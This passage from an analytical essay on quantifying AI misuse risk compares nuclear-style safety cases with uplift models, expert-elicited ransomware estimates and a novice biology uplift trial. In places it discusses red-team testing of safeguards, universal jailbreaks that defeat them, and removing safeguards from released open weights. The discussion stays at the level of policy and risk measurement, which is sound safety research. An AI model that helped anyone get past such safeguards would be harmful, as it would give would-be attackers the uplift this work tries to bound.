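where f(t) describes how the time people spend varies from one attempt to another. The integral is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, so it corresponds to 1 − P_E in the security risk equation. The number of attempts, a, corresponds to attack frequency and D to the consequence. The model's output is therefore an unconditional risk per year. The company calculates R with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the second case uses p_pre where the definitions call for p_none, apparently by mistake.)

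The safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

For example, a novice who makes three requests a day needs 60 days to make 180 requests. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 120 days, the novice needs 180 days to reach the same chance of success they would have had after 60 days using an assistant without safeguards.

### How the verdict depends on the number of attempts

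Clymer and colleagues print no values for these inputs, but invented ones show how the model behaves. Suppose that half of all novices give up after 60 days and the other half after 180, and that the safeguards triple the time an attempt takes:

| | Chance of success within 60 days | Chance of success within 180 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6% |
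| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |

If a successful attempt does 100 units of harm, the assistant adds 5.45 units per attempt without safeguards and 0.7 with them. The safeguards remove 87 percent of the uplift, regardless of the number of attempts.

The safety case, however, has to show that the uplift stays below a yearly limit. If the limit is 10 units, then with the same red-team results the company passes if there are two attempts a year, which add 1.4 units, and fails if there are twenty, which add 14. The company can pass with at most 14 attempts a year, so someone has to judge whether there will be more.

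The model also assumes that a fixed number of attempts occur each year, with or without the assistant, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Suppose that ten people a year would try without the assistant, and that five more try because they expect it to help. The risk rises from 5.5 units a year to 18.75, an uplift of 13.25, but the model with ten attempts gives only 7. Fixing the number at 15 gives 10.5, which is still too low because the model then also counts 15 attempts in the world without the assistant.

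Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that all of them can be made conservative. An expert could do that here by choosing an even larger number of attempts, or the model could use a different number for each situation. Either way, the expert has to judge how many people the assistant would encourage to try.

### Three months against one

The paper does give numbers for one calculation, of how quickly the company must react. The company promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. To check that this is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day in the simulation, someone releases a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards for any request.

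Attempts already under way keep the chance of success they have reached, but from then on that chance grows as fast as it would with no safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the yearly risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The company needs one month, so it has two months to spare.

The delay exists because a novice's attempt takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues say responding in one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They also assume the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start. If news of the jailbreak prompted more people to try, the risk would climb faster and the company would probably have less than three months to respond.

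### Two arguments from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of misuse safety case. In an "inability" case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to cause harm. In a "red teamed" case, the developer accepts that the model has the capability and argues that the mitigations are sufficient. The example from Clymer and colleagues is of this second kind.

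An inability case can leave out the number of attempts because a model that gives no help adds no risk, however many people ask. The 2026 proposal to exempt some reactors from most security requirements uses similar logic. But tests of an AI model can only show that it scores below some threshold. A model below the threshold might still help a little, and the total effect of that help depends on how many people use the model.

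A safety case based on red teaming leaves out the number of attempts at a different point, the step from test results to overall risk. Shah and colleagues say that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that "more research is needed to relate that to overall risk". The missing pieces include estimates of attempts and damage, and the uplift model is one proposal for combining these with the test results.

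To allow for attackers who try harder than its own testers, Google DeepMind may give the red team full knowledge of the mitigations, or loosen them to make the system easier to attack. These advantages help the tests represent one determined attacker. It is harder to say whether they also compensate for there being thousands of attackers, each with their own ideas.

Beliefs about real attackers still influence the approach before testing starts. Specialists choose the "most plausible" routes to harm and estimate the damage each could do, and the company builds its capability tests around those routes. Shah and colleagues also want to prepare for some severe risks before they start to look likely, so a route might still be considered even if few attempts were expected.

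### Models that estimate attackers and attempts

Some researchers do estimate how many people will attack and how often. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

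A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method in full.

One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The attackers are gangs of about ten people who rent their software from larger criminal groups. To estimate the number of such gangs, the researchers started with about 700 "affiliates", the gangs and individuals who carry out attacks for the larger groups. They counted 200 of these as gangs of the right size and assumed that 40 percent of those gangs attack small and medium-sized companies, which leaves 80. They then applied two more percentages, for the type of extortion and the way into the network, which reduced the number to about 10.

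The researchers then estimated how many attacks a gang could attempt in a year. At roughly five person-days per attempt, six active members could make six attempts a week, but the researchers thought this was too many for a small group to organise and halved it, giving about 150 a year. Records of past attacks suggested 350, and they settled on 200.

With a 6.4 percent chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or $102 million a year. As a check, they worked out what the gangs would earn. If every affiliate earned at the same rate, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, not far from a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. Nobody could run a similar check on attacks against nuclear plants, because they produce no such income.

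The estimates are still wide. In this table, the brackets hold the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| | Little or no AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task in the chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Yearly loss | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

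The first two losses are almost equal, but they are different kinds of figure. The $102 million is a simple product, while the other two losses are the most likely values from 100,000 simulated samples. The averages are well above those values because the distributions have long upper tails.

The range of 1 to 40 for the number of gangs without AI is probably too narrow. The researchers varied the percentages but kept the number of affiliates fixed at 700. That number is also an assumption, based partly on the size of one large criminal group at its peak.

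The table also conflicts with the assumption that the number of attempts is fixed. Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year with little or no AI, about 2,600 with the AI of late 2025 and about 4,400 with the strongest AI. In this model, AI therefore makes attacks more common as well as more successful. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that drove the increase in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts raise the risk of getting caught.

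### Who supplied the numbers

The estimates in the two columns with AI came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary security experts. Murray and colleagues also put the ransomware questions to nine of the 43 human experts they approached. Each expert read descriptions of test tasks that an AI system could solve. For each factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and gave a second set of estimates.

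The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step of an attack succeeds were, on average, within 6 percent of the human experts' estimates. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage differed much more, and were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about these quantities than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

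The number of attempts is one of several large sources of uncertainty. In the simulated estimates for the AI of late 2025, the 95th percentile is about 16 times the 5th for the number of gangs, about 8 times for attempts per gang, and 34 times for the overall chance of success. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contribute similar amounts to the uncertainty in the total. Leaving out attack frequency would therefore narrow the range but still leave it wide.

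Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out and assume that attackers can fully use the AI system, because they think determined people can already get around most safeguards. They suggest adding the chance of getting past safeguards as another factor, which red-team tests could help estimate. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

The method works least well for attacks that don't happen now. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked a uranium processing plant, the number of attackers and the number of attempts both start at zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The researchers describe this as a different modelling problem, because someone would have to choose the new numbers from scratch. A novice's attempt to cause mass deaths with an AI system's help is much closer to this case than to ransomware.

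A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether dividing the risk into factors helps, and suspects that experts would give better estimates if they were told the model's abilities and asked directly for the yearly risk. That could be true, especially if the experts know more about a model than its test scores. But a single figure hides the reasons for disagreement. Two experts might both estimate $100 million a year, one expecting many weak attacks and the other a few strong ones, and then disagree about whether a new safeguard was worth having. For common crimes such as ransomware, researchers could check both methods' estimates against what happens over the next few years.

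*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, falls between assuming an attack and estimating its frequency. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. The paper divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage that would follow. GovAI also surveyed security experts and forecasters in 2025. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the skill to write elite attack software widely available.

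That estimate is conditional on a capability, not on an attempt. Respondents had to consider whether people with the new skill would use it, so their answers include attack frequency even though nobody asked them to estimate it separately.

### A trial in which everybody tried

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly measured success given an attempt. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and paid them to work on five biology tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

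Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures estimate two success curves in the uplift model at a single point, 156 hours of work. The 6.6 percent corresponds to p_none, and the 5.2 percent roughly corresponds to p_pre, because the models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The trial does not measure a, since the researchers arranged for every participant to try.

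A real novice's chances could be lower than these, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, set up the equipment or join the tasks into one continuous project. The chances could also be higher, because the participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks.

The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with language models and 19 percent without. Because so few people in either group finished, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. If language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

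Other measurements from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with language models than without them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

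None of these figures is an upper limit on what 2026 models can do. Most of the models in the trial date from the first half of 2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before it ended. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and people may have become better at using them, so only a new trial could show how much the 1.4 has changed. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

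The participants' opinions may also be relevant to how many people try. Over the eight weeks, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had the models became less convinced. Someone deciding whether to attempt something dangerous relies on how much they expect an AI system to help. If people expect too much, an AI model could increase the number of attempts more than it increases the chance of success.

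### What developers and the European Union ask for

Murray and colleagues write that AI developers usually follow "if-then" rules, under which a developer adds certain protections if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. They object that nobody measures the risk itself under such rules, so nobody can say how much the protections reduce it or whether they are enough.

The three largest developers' documents from 2025 start from what a model can do, not from how often people attempt misuse. Clymer and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that several of its tests showed its models were close to its "high risk threshold", which describes capability given an attempt and gives no likelihood that anyone will try. Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, which it later switched on, but that probability concerns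 the model's capabilities, not the people who might misuse it. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company checks whether a model has the capability to cause harm and adds security and other mitigations if it does.

Each company still has to decide which attackers to consider. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons both concerned help for people with only basic technical training. This describes a reference attacker, but in much less detail than a nuclear regulator would.

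The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk, meaning a risk that could affect society on a large scale. The probability of harm from deliberate misuse depends on how many people try, so a capability test isn't enough to estimate it.

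But the code doesn't require a separate estimate of attempts, and it lets developers give the probability as a number or in words. Developers are also supposed to define unacceptable levels of risk in terms of the model's capabilities, but using risk estimates to define them is optional. A developer could therefore report that harm is "unlikely" without saying whether it expects few people to try or most attempts to fail.

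## Would a case built on an assumed attempt hold for AI misuse?

A developer could copy the nuclear approach by assuming that someone tries to misuse a model and limiting what would follow. Such a case could show how much the model helps one kind of attacker. But because releasing the model may lead more people to try, the case would also have to limit the number of attempts to show that the release is safe.

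### A draft case

The draft below has four claims, with invented figures:

| Claim | What the developer asserts | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A novice works alone, with less than $30,000, up to two years and an ordinary account | The design basis threat (DBT) |
| Help | This attacker gets useful help past the safeguards in at most 25 percent of attempts | 1 − P_E, which mock assaults test |
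| Harm | Useful help raises the chance of doing 1,000 units of harm from 1 to 5 percent | C, the consequence |
| Attempts | At most 10 people a year try | Attack frequency, which most nuclear assessments leave out |

Without the model, an attempt does 10 units of harm on average. With it, a quarter of attempts have a 5 percent chance of success and the rest have a 1 percent chance. The average chance is 2 percent, which corresponds to 20 units of harm per attempt. The first three claims therefore support the conditional conclusion that the model adds at most 10 units per attempt. With the fourth claim, the limit is 100 added units a year, provided that the same ten people would have tried without the model.

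Help and harm need separate evidence because a useful answer may not lead to a successful attack. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from about the same period, language models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, reports that experts find uplift in biology hard to measure partly because so much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice rather than from written instructions.

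### Nobody sets the attacker

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the DBT, and a plant can't choose an easier one, whereas AI developers decide for themselves which attacker to assume. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that they had little in common. Magic, a start-up, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Meta referred to "low and moderate skill actors", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Two companies could both report that a novice gets help 25 percent of the time, even if one had tested biology graduates and the other had tested people with no scientific training.

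The time an attacker has can matter as much as their training. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated that, of people willing to spend a month trying to make a virus for an attack, about a third would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year. But the forecasters he surveyed put a science graduate's chance of success at 0.8 percent after three months and 7 percent after twelve. On those figures, 63 percent of successes would come from the few who spent at least a year. Assuming a reference attacker with only three months would leave out most of the danger, so the draft allows two years.

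Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The draft's novice would be at the second level for money ($1,000 to $50,000) and the highest for time (more than six months). Developers would fix the profile before testing, as medical researchers register their plans before a trial. Developers could still choose different attackers, but readers could see how they differ. The proposal is a master's project at Tsinghua University and has no official standing.

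Earlier proposals also do not set a standard attacker for all developers. RAND, a research organisation, sorted the people who might steal an AI model into five tiers, including a lone professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) suggested that MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of hackers' methods, or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, build shared knowledge bases about attackers' behaviour. These would help developers choose realistic attackers, but someone would still need the authority to decide which ones a model must withstand. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, companies often define the scope of outside testing themselves, and nothing requires them to act on the results.

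A case about novices also doesn't cover stronger attackers. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear plant can leave attackers beyond the DBT to the government, but an AI developer could do the same only if a government agreed to take responsibility for them.

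### Tests that go out of date

An AI developer can test its defence more often than a plant can. A plant would need decades of mock assaults to show that its P_E is at least 0.9, but a red team can make hundreds of attempts in a few weeks. If 60 out of 300 attempts obtained useful help, the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate would be about 24 percent, just low enough for the draft case. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent.

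The result can also go out of date quickly, because people can copy a bypass. Someone who finds a jailbreak can post it online for strangers to use the same day, whereas a gap in a plant's fence helps only people who go to that plant. If a public jailbreak always worked, every attempt in the draft case would get help, and the harm per attempt would rise from 20 units to 50.

For this reason, the hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps testing after release. Its red team can look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets. The developer pays people who report new ones, buys those on sale at prices a novice could afford, and updates its model and filters every 24 hours.

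Daily updates work best against an attacker who needs many rounds of questions over several months. A novice who asked three questions a day would get only about three answers from a jailbreak before the next update. But if they could ask everything in one afternoon and save the answers, the update would come too late. In either case, the developer should date the claim about help and withdraw it if a new jailbreak makes it false.

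### Bans and released weights

Guards can stop an assault that has already started, and account bans can sometimes stop misuse that is already under way. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer temporarily suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, bans them if they continue, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to return under another name.

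Like an alarm at a plant, a ban helps only if the attacker still has enough left to do. If each harmful request has an independent 2 percent chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who needs 180 requests would avoid a ban about 3 percent of the time, while one who needs five would avoid it 90 percent of the time. A ban can't take back answers the attacker already has, and it doesn't stop them from using another company's model.

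Developers can't ban users from some of those models. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them, run the model in private and remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor these users or recall the copies. A safety case for such a model can't rely on refusals or bans, so the developer would have to test the model with its safeguards removed and show that it gave the attacker little help. That claim would have to remain true for as long as copies existed, even as people found better ways to use them.

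Open-weight models also affect the safety case for a closed model. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. A closed model adds little risk once an attacker can get the same help from an open one.

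### Harm that depends on other people

A plant's owner knows how much radioactive material is on the site and how many people live nearby, so an analyst can set some upper bound on the harm an attack could cause. The harm from AI misuse depends on later steps that the developer doesn't control. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) explains that an attacker who has a pathogen's genetic sequence still has to turn it into a living organism, grow and test it, and disperse it. Companies that sell DNA may refuse the order, the police may intervene, and health services may contain the outbreak. If DNA sellers stopped checking orders, a safety case's claim about harm could become false without any change to the model.

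Even with present defences, estimates of the harm vary widely. Righetti puts the chance that an attack with an engineered virus grows into an epidemic at 10 to 40 percent, and the deaths from such an epidemic at 100,000 to 10 million. A developer that cautiously used the highest figure for every input might conclude that even trivial help to an attacker was unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

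### When AI adds attackers

The most serious problem with the draft case is that releasing the model may lead some people to attempt attacks they otherwise wouldn't. A stronger fence at a nuclear plant probably discourages attackers, so an analyst who ignores that effect underestimates the fence's value. A developer who ignores how a release changes the number of attempts may instead overestimate the release's safety.

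*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) claims that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make one, and that AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a similar idea from the writer Holden Karnofsky, that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the skills to people who want to use one.

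A conditional case covers part of this effect. If some people would have tried anyway and failed, better skills raise their chance of success, which the case includes. It leaves out people who would not have tried without the model. Suppose that attempts in the draft case rise from 10 to 50 a year:

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per attempt (units) | Expected successes per year |
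|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10 | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| With the model, same number of attempts | 10 | 2% | 20 | 0.2 |
| With the model, more attempts | 50 | 2% | 20 | 1 |

Harm per attempt doubles whether or not more people try. The expected number of successes doubles if the number of attempts stays at 10, but rises tenfold if attempts increase to 50.

In a report for GovAI, Righetti estimates this effect for people who try to start an epidemic alone or in a very small group. He imagines AI that enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. In his model, the number of people able to engineer such a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. He also assumes that the share of science graduates who try each year doubles, from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million. The rate also doubles for people without a science degree, but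 stays the same for those with doctorates in laboratory biology. Together, these changes raise the model's yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent.

For science graduates, the chance of success in the laboratory rises from 1 to 11 percent. A conditional case would include that elevenfold increase and leave out only the doubling in attempts. If nobody became more likely to try, the yearly chance with AI would be lower by a little under half, using Righetti's central values. But the doubling is a judgement about people who have not yet acted. If attempts rose tenfold instead, the conditional case would leave out an increase almost as large as the one it included.

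A developer can respond by reporting the number of attempts above which its case would fail. Suppose the company in the draft case accepts up to 300 units of added harm a year. Without the model, ten attempts a year cause 100 units of harm. With the model, each attempt causes 20 units, so 20 attempts cause 400, which is 300 more. The case therefore holds only if the release no more than doubles the number of attempts. Outsiders can then dispute whether attempts would more than double.

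The developer can also limit who can try. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Righetti puts the yearly rate of attempts among people with doctorates in laboratory biology at about 0.3 in a million. At that rate, 10,000 vetted biologists would make about one attempt every 330 years. The true rate could be higher, because people with bad intentions might seek out or steal vetted accounts. But a claim about 10,000 identified people is much easier to defend than one about everybody with an internet connection.

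### Misuse that can be counted

The number of attempts a public model faces depends on the kind of misuse. Righetti's rates for making a virus imply about three attempts a year worldwide without AI and about five with it, if they also apply to people who would fail. Fraud and computer intrusion are far more common, and developers can see some cases on their own services.

AI developers publish some of the misuse they find. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a data-theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. In November it reported a spying campaign against about 30 targets that had succeeded in a few cases. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024.

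These reports show that attempts happen, but the attempts can't simply be added up. The extortion campaign could count as one attempt or as 17, and a "network" could contain a few people or many. Each company decides which cases to publish and can report only those it detects. An attacker who hides well, or who uses an open model on their own computer, does not appear in any company's count.

Murray and colleagues had similar trouble with records of cybercrime. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, so failed attempts are missing. Victims may not notice an attack, or may keep quiet about it to protect their reputations. Old records can also mislead because criminals change their methods. The Cl0p ransomware group, for example, used to lock victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it.

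A developer could estimate how many misuse attempts its monitoring team misses by having testers attempt misuse through ordinary accounts without telling the team. If the team caught 40 of 100 test attempts and 200 real ones, the total number of real attempts would be about 500. That estimate would be too low if real attackers hid better than the testers, and it would not include attempts on other companies' models.

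Rough counts are enough to estimate yearly harm and check the estimate against later losses, so there is little reason to assume a single attempt for these crimes. A developer can also look for AI's effect on the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues call the ratio of attacks with AI to attacks without it "volume uplift". In their models, which used simulated experts, it was largest for phishing by amateurs and for data breaches. With mass-casualty attacks, a developer might see no attempts for years, which would be weak evidence of whether the next model would lead someone to try.

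### Likelihood estimates or capability thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether developers should also estimate how likely these rare attacks are. Righetti wants developers to turn test results into risk estimates, because people can't judge from a result such as "10 percent more graduates succeed" how much to worry. In his central estimate, that result and AI help with planning together lead to about 12,000 extra deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. This would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and could allow regulators to set limits on expected harm.

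Righetti also asked six specialists and five forecasters with strong records to review his work and give their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent, close to his figures. But they were reviewing his model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than similar estimates from people who had worked without seeing it.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test of expert review. The researchers replaced three figures in a ransomware scenario with false ones and warned the reviewer that some values might be wrong. For all three, the reviewer's comments pointed back towards the original figure. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and a common crime with plenty of records.

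Supporters of capability thresholds can point out that estimates for rare attacks are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent. He also notes that Bunn and Mueller reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism using similar models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are the most common approach for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because reliable risk estimates are lacking. With a threshold, a developer can act on a test result without first estimating how many terrorists there are.

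But choosing the threshold still requires a view about likelihood, much as choosing a design basis threat does. A regulator could combine the two approaches by using estimates like Righetti's, with their full ranges, to choose the reference attacker and the amount of help that would trigger stronger safeguards. Developers could then test each model against that standard without forecasting attempts anew each time, as long as the regulator regularly checked whether AI was attracting more attackers.

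The tests would also have to be large enough to show whether a model had crossed the threshold. The trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 people, was large enough to test Righetti's threshold of ten extra percentage points, if that threshold applied to its core tasks. The upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval for the gain from language models is about 6 or 7 points, which is below the threshold. But the trial was too small to rule out a gain of 5 points, and it mostly tested models from the first half of 2025.
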